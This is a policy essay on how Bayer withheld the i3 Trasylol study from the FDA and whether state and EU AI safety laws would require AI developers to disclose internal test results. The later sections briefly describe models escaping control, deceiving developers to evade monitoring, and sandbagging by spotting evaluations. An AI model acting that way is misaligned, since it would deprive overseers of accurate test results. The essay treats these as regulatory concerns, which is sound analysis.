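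His concern about speculation applies less to the i3 study than to most withheld information. The FDA published the finding two days after Bayer's call, so a jury would have needed little speculation to conclude that the agency would also have passed on an earlier report. A label change would have been harder to predict. But the ruling also addressed who may judge a company's dealings with the FDA, and the facts of the case did not affect that question. Justice Stevens had written in *Buckman* that he would see things differently if the agency itself had found fraud, but the FDA had made no such finding against Bayer.

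The evidence about the i3 study that remained admissible was of limited use. The preliminary report could show Bayer's knowledge only from September 2006 onward, and surgeons could read the FDA's warning starting September 29. Bayer's failure to pass on the results could therefore have directly affected only patients who had surgery between those dates. Other patients had to rely on evidence of what Bayer knew from other sources.

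The Supreme Court's worry about needless submissions has some basis. Slides from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2021) describe how companies sent the FDA large numbers of uninformative reports about drugs still in trials, often of single strokes or heart attacks in people who were likely to have them anyway. The agency eventually raised the threshold for reporting. This is a good reason to filter individual cases, but it doesn't justify leaving out a study of 66,000 patients. The FDA would have needed only minutes to read a short notice that such a study had begun.

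### The incentive not to look

A stricter duty to report could also lead companies to run fewer studies. Avorn, a Harvard professor of medicine, argued in *Dangerous Deception* that it is naive to expect companies to pay willingly for research that could ruin a lucrative product. He quoted a memo in which a Bayer executive opposed a study of the risks of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that the company sold as Baycol and withdrew in 2001. The executive wrote that Bayer would have to hand over bad news if the FDA asked for it, "but if we don't have it, we can't give it to them." The French drug bulletin Prescrire commented that the executive had understood the incentives correctly.

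The memo records one executive's reasoning, and Bayer did study cerivastatin. In *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (2004), Bruce Psaty, Curt Furberg and two colleagues examined company documents from a Texas trial. All four had been paid experts for patients suing Bayer. They found that by December 1999 internal analyses put the risk of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous muscle breakdown, at about ten times that of similar drugs. They found no sign that Bayer had published these analyses or given them to regulators. The company then ran an observational study of muscle disease in general, which missed fatal cases and was too small to answer the question. A company can therefore avoid confirming a risk by running an inadequate study as well as by running none.

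Bayer's lawyer responded that the company had given the FDA all the information the rules required, according to Harder in *Dangerous Practices*. KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records* reports that Bayer also said an FDA audit had found no deficiencies in its practices. Bayer and its critics could both be right. Bayer's scientists had analyzed case reports in the FDA's own database, so the company could have submitted every case on time and still not disclosed the pattern it saw in them.

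The i3 study is weak evidence against Avorn's argument, even though Bayer paid for it voluntarily, spending $700,000 according to Pringle. Mangano had already published his results when Bayer first approached i3, and by the time Bayer approved the study, it knew that an FDA committee would meet to discuss the drug. Bayer had less to lose from a bad result than it would have had a year earlier, and a good result would have been valuable. A company would have much less reason to commission such a study of a drug that nobody had yet questioned.

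*Dangerous Deception* recommended public funding for evaluations of drug safety, and Psaty and colleagues wanted Congress to pay for independent reviews. Public funding would deal with both problems, since a company could neither decline to run the study nor see the results first. But it would not by itself give regulators the data. BART was independent of Bayer, yet in November 2007 FDA officials expected to wait at least six weeks for more of its results and had no power to make the Canadian investigators hand them over. Public funders would have to make prompt sharing a condition of the money.

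### The 2007 Act

Avorn also complained that the FDA could not force companies to run studies. Before 2007 the agency could require research on a drug already on sale only in a few situations, such as when it had approved the drug early on limited evidence. Otherwise it relied on companies' promises, and Harder reports that more than half of the promised studies never took place.

The FDA Amendments Act, signed on September 27, 2007, let the agency order a study when there are signs of a serious risk. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) explains that the agency must first find that reports of adverse events will not answer the question, and that it can order a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough. The company must keep to a timetable. Fines can reach $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, rising to as much as $10 million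 if the company continues the violation. The Act also allowed the FDA to require label changes and risk-management plans, and expanded the public registration of clinical trials.

If these powers had existed in early 2006, the FDA could have responded to Mangano's study by ordering Bayer to do an analysis much like i3's. The agency would then have known about the study from the start and had dates for the protocol and the final report. But Bayer commissioned the i3 study voluntarily. The Act requires periodic status reports for voluntary safety studies, and companies may include these in the annual report they already had to send. The Act introduced fines for failing to report, but it did not require companies to report any sooner.

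Trial registration would probably not have revealed the i3 study either, because it was an observational study, not a clinical trial. In January 2007 Bayer paid $8 million to settle claims by 30 states that it had told the FDA about Baycol's risks without adequately warning doctors and patients. Bayer denied wrongdoing but agreed to register most of its clinical studies and post the results, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $8 Million, Multi-State Settlement with Bayer Corporation* (2007). Pringle contends that this agreement obliged Bayer to post the i3 study, but the terms she cites cover clinical trials and require registration when a study begins, and the i3 study had begun months before the settlement.

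On the November 2007 press call, a reporter asked whether the FDA could have used its new powers, which were not due to take effect until March 2008, on Trasylol. An official listed the three main ones as risk-management plans, required studies and label changes. He did not think the FDA would have handled things differently, though he added that it was hard to apply the powers retroactively. He was describing how the agency had dealt with the studies it knew about. None of the three powers would have required Bayer to announce a study it had started on its own.

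## Duties on AI developers to share internal safety results

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states have since passed their own disclosure laws.

California's SB 53 grew out of a failed bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 proposal to regulate the largest models, and then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew lessons from industries that had withheld damaging research, including tobacco companies' work on smoking and oil companies' work on climate change. Newsom signed SB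 53 in September 2025. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The legislature justified the law by saying that companies research the effects of their own technology, but that not all of them report enough about it to protect the public.

New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. None of these proponents appears to have cited Trasylol, so the comparison with Bayer rests on the facts of that case.

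### What developers must send, and when

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or a model escaping control. A harm like the one i3 reported would not qualify no matter how many people died, because the deaths would be spread over thousands of separate operations.

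Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk and responds to it, but doesn't contain test results. Each law also requires developers to report harmful or dangerous incidents to an authority. The i3 report was a test result rather than a framework or an incident report, so the rules on test results and risk assessments matter most for the comparison.

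In California, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified model, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain nearly the same two requirements.

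The European Union asks for much more. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and regulators presume that a company following it meets the Act's requirements, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, companies must give the European Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by independent outside evaluators. The company may redact only what national security law requires.

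| | Risk findings the authority receives | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of internal-use assessments, normally quarterly | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Summaries of internal-use assessments, normally quarterly | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
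| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Summaries of internal-use assessments, normally quarterly | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluation results, samples and outside reports when a model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

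The states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could begin enforcing the EU's rules on August 2, 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Would these rules have caught the Trasylol study?

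Suppose an AI company hires an outside firm to study a model already on sale, and the preliminary results look bad a week before a public hearing on the model's safety.

Under the state laws, the company would probably not have to reveal that the study existed. The published summaries are due only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the quarterly summaries cover only its own use of its models, so neither would cover a study of the risks from a model customers already use. The company would have to report such studies if it had promised to in its framework, because breaking the framework is itself a violation. The EU code also does not require notice that a study has begun, but the AI Office can ask a company to describe all the evaluations it has carried out under the code, even if officials do not know about a particular study. The FDA had no such routine way of learning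 about the i3 study in the summer of 2006.

The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the speaker acted reasonably and in good faith. This rule might apply to a company that behaved at a hearing as Bayer did. But Cyrus gave the 2006 committee an accurate answer about randomized trials, and a company could defend a similar answer by pointing out that nobody had asked about other research.

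The state laws also do not clearly require a company to share a preliminary result that it doubts. They call for summaries of assessments but let the company decide when an assessment is finished. The EU code is stricter before a model goes on sale, since it makes no exception for relevant results that the company distrusts. After that, the company must update its report within a "reasonable amount of time" if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Under such a rule, Weidmann and Sprenger could have argued that a study with doubtful methods gave them no such grounds. The code also calls for updates every six months on a company's most capable models, but only if the model has changed.

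Rules on who is responsible would have helped at Bayer only if they were quite specific. New York and Illinois require large developers to register a contact person and two backups, but the contact only has to answer the authority's inquiries, not volunteer findings. California requires only that the developer's framework describe its internal governance. The EU code goes further and suggests that at least one executive who is not in charge of research or products should monitor how the company manages risk, which would keep the job away from the people with the most to lose from a bad result. Still, Bayer had a designated FDA contact, Rozycki, and he and two colleagues were supposed to mention the study on July 17. None of the four regimes makes one named person responsible for delivering a particular finding by a particular date.

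#### Contractors who speak up

Walker, who told the FDA about the i3 study, was not a Bayer employee. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sprenger and Weidmann would have fitted that description at an AI company, but an outside researcher in Walker's position would not. Earlier versions of California's SB 53 referred to an "employee", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly had wording that would have covered someone in Walker's position, since it defined employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who work on these risks.

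New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law protects individuals who work as independent contractors, but it is less clear that it would protect a contracting firm's employee against that firm's client.

The EU offers the broadest protection. Its whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information acquired through work for it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter still considered existing legal protection too limited, and recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel.

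AI companies also pay contractors to test their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind paid outside evaluators for their time and let them choose their methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Such an evaluator may know about a bad result and still depend on the client to report it, much as i3 did. The EU code reduces this dependence because outside evaluators' own reports go to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

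#### Who can enforce the duties

In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. Members of the public can report an incident to the authorities, and in California a covered employee can sue over retaliation, but neither the public nor the employee can force a company to hand over a finding. In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules for these models, although companies that build products on a model can lodge complaints.

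This resembles the drug rules that Middlebrooks applied in his 2010 order, which treated the duty to inform the FDA as a matter for the federal government alone. But the state AI laws leave other legal duties intact, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. Developers must also publish some of their risk summaries, and a court would have less reason to treat a misleading public summary as an issue between the company and its regulator.

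Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, a check that Bayer never faced. It is the first state to do so (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's legislature considered audits starting in 2030 but dropped them. The Illinois auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, and the company cannot make payment depend on the outcome. An auditor might therefore find an assessment that the company had left out of a quarterly summary. But the audit tests compliance with the law, so it would not fault a company for withholding a study that the law did not require it to disclose. A yearly audit would also have come too late to help a committee that met one week after the results arrived.

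### Why incident reports would miss most test results

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, but a bad test result would seldom trigger one. The states define a "critical safety incident" mainly by the harm done, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if somebody is hurt. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which counts even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, so a company could learn from such a test that its model deceives the people monitoring it and have no incident to report. The FDA's 15-day rule had a similar gap, since it covered harm to individual patients and fitted the i3 findings badly.

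The EU code's deadlines for reporting incidents also begin only after something has gone wrong, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach. The company's final report must include any related patterns it noticed while monitoring the model, including near misses, but by the time officials see these warning signs, the incident may already have hurt people. These reports go to European authorities, and none of the four regimes expressly requires a company to warn governments elsewhere. After admitting its mistake, Bayer notified other regulators as well as the FDA, according to BioSpace's *Bayer Corporation Acknowledges That New Trasylol Study Was Not Disclosed*.

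### Objections to wider disclosure

A worrying early test score may come from a badly designed test, and publishing it could frighten customers away from a useful model. That is a stronger reason not to publish results than not to report them to a regulator. The state laws already exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and a company can include its doubts in anything it submits. The Trasylol case also suggests that experts can handle uncertain evidence, since the advisers who saw the i3 results in 2007 still voted to keep the drug on sale.

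A broad duty could also give regulators more paperwork than they can handle. AI companies test their models constantly, and the EU code calls for quick automated evaluations throughout development. Sending every result to an authority would be pointless. But few companies train models at this level. The EU safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, though the drafters warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should make it easier to hire staff as the work increases. Regulators could also limit early notices to formal studies of specified dangers, and a notice that such a study has started need only be a paragraph long.

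The most serious objection is that companies will test less if they must report what they find. The Bayer executive who wrote the cerivastatin memo reasoned this way. Governments can make the tests compulsory, as the EU has done. The states' laws are weaker on this point because each developer writes its own framework. The developer must follow that framework and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, so outsiders would probably notice if it abandoned a test, but they would have more trouble noticing if it had left a test out from the start.

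Some findings are dangerous to spread because they could help an attacker, such as a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon. The state laws let companies redact what they publish, and they restrict which officials can read reports on internal use. But the company chooses what to redact, and in Illinois even the state's copy of the audit report is redacted. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives nearly everything, which makes it better able to judge a finding but also a more attractive target for thieves. Where publication would help manage the risks, the code also has companies publish summaries without the sensitive details, so the public can learn that a problem exists while only officials see the rest.

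### Where the comparison is weak

The FDA licenses drugs, and it could back a request that Bayer stop selling Trasylol with the threat of further action. No state in this group requires a license to release an AI model, and none of the three laws lets the agency that receives a report order a dangerous model off the market. A finding sent to California's emergency office may therefore lead only to a warning to other officials. The European Commission has powers closer to the FDA's, since it can demand access to a model or order a recall.

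The FDA also had statisticians who could reanalyze i3's data, and everyone agreed on how to count deaths in the hospital. AI evaluators usually measure something less direct, such as whether a model can answer questions that would help someone make a weapon, and then have to estimate how likely real harm is. Companies may test for the same danger in different ways. The EU code also warns that models may detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform. An AI regulator could therefore find a result, good or bad, harder to interpret than the FDA found i3's.

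Models also change much faster than drugs. In September 2006, surgeons were using the same compound that patients in i3's records had received up to three years earlier. An AI company may retrain or replace a model within months, so a quarterly summary can describe a system that customers no longer use. This makes old findings less useful and delays in disclosure more harmful.

The case for disclosure is stronger in AI than it was for Trasylol. Mangano, Karkouti and the BART investigators could all study the drug without Bayer's help, because hospitals had it and kept patient records. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them, so the developer's own results may be the only evidence.
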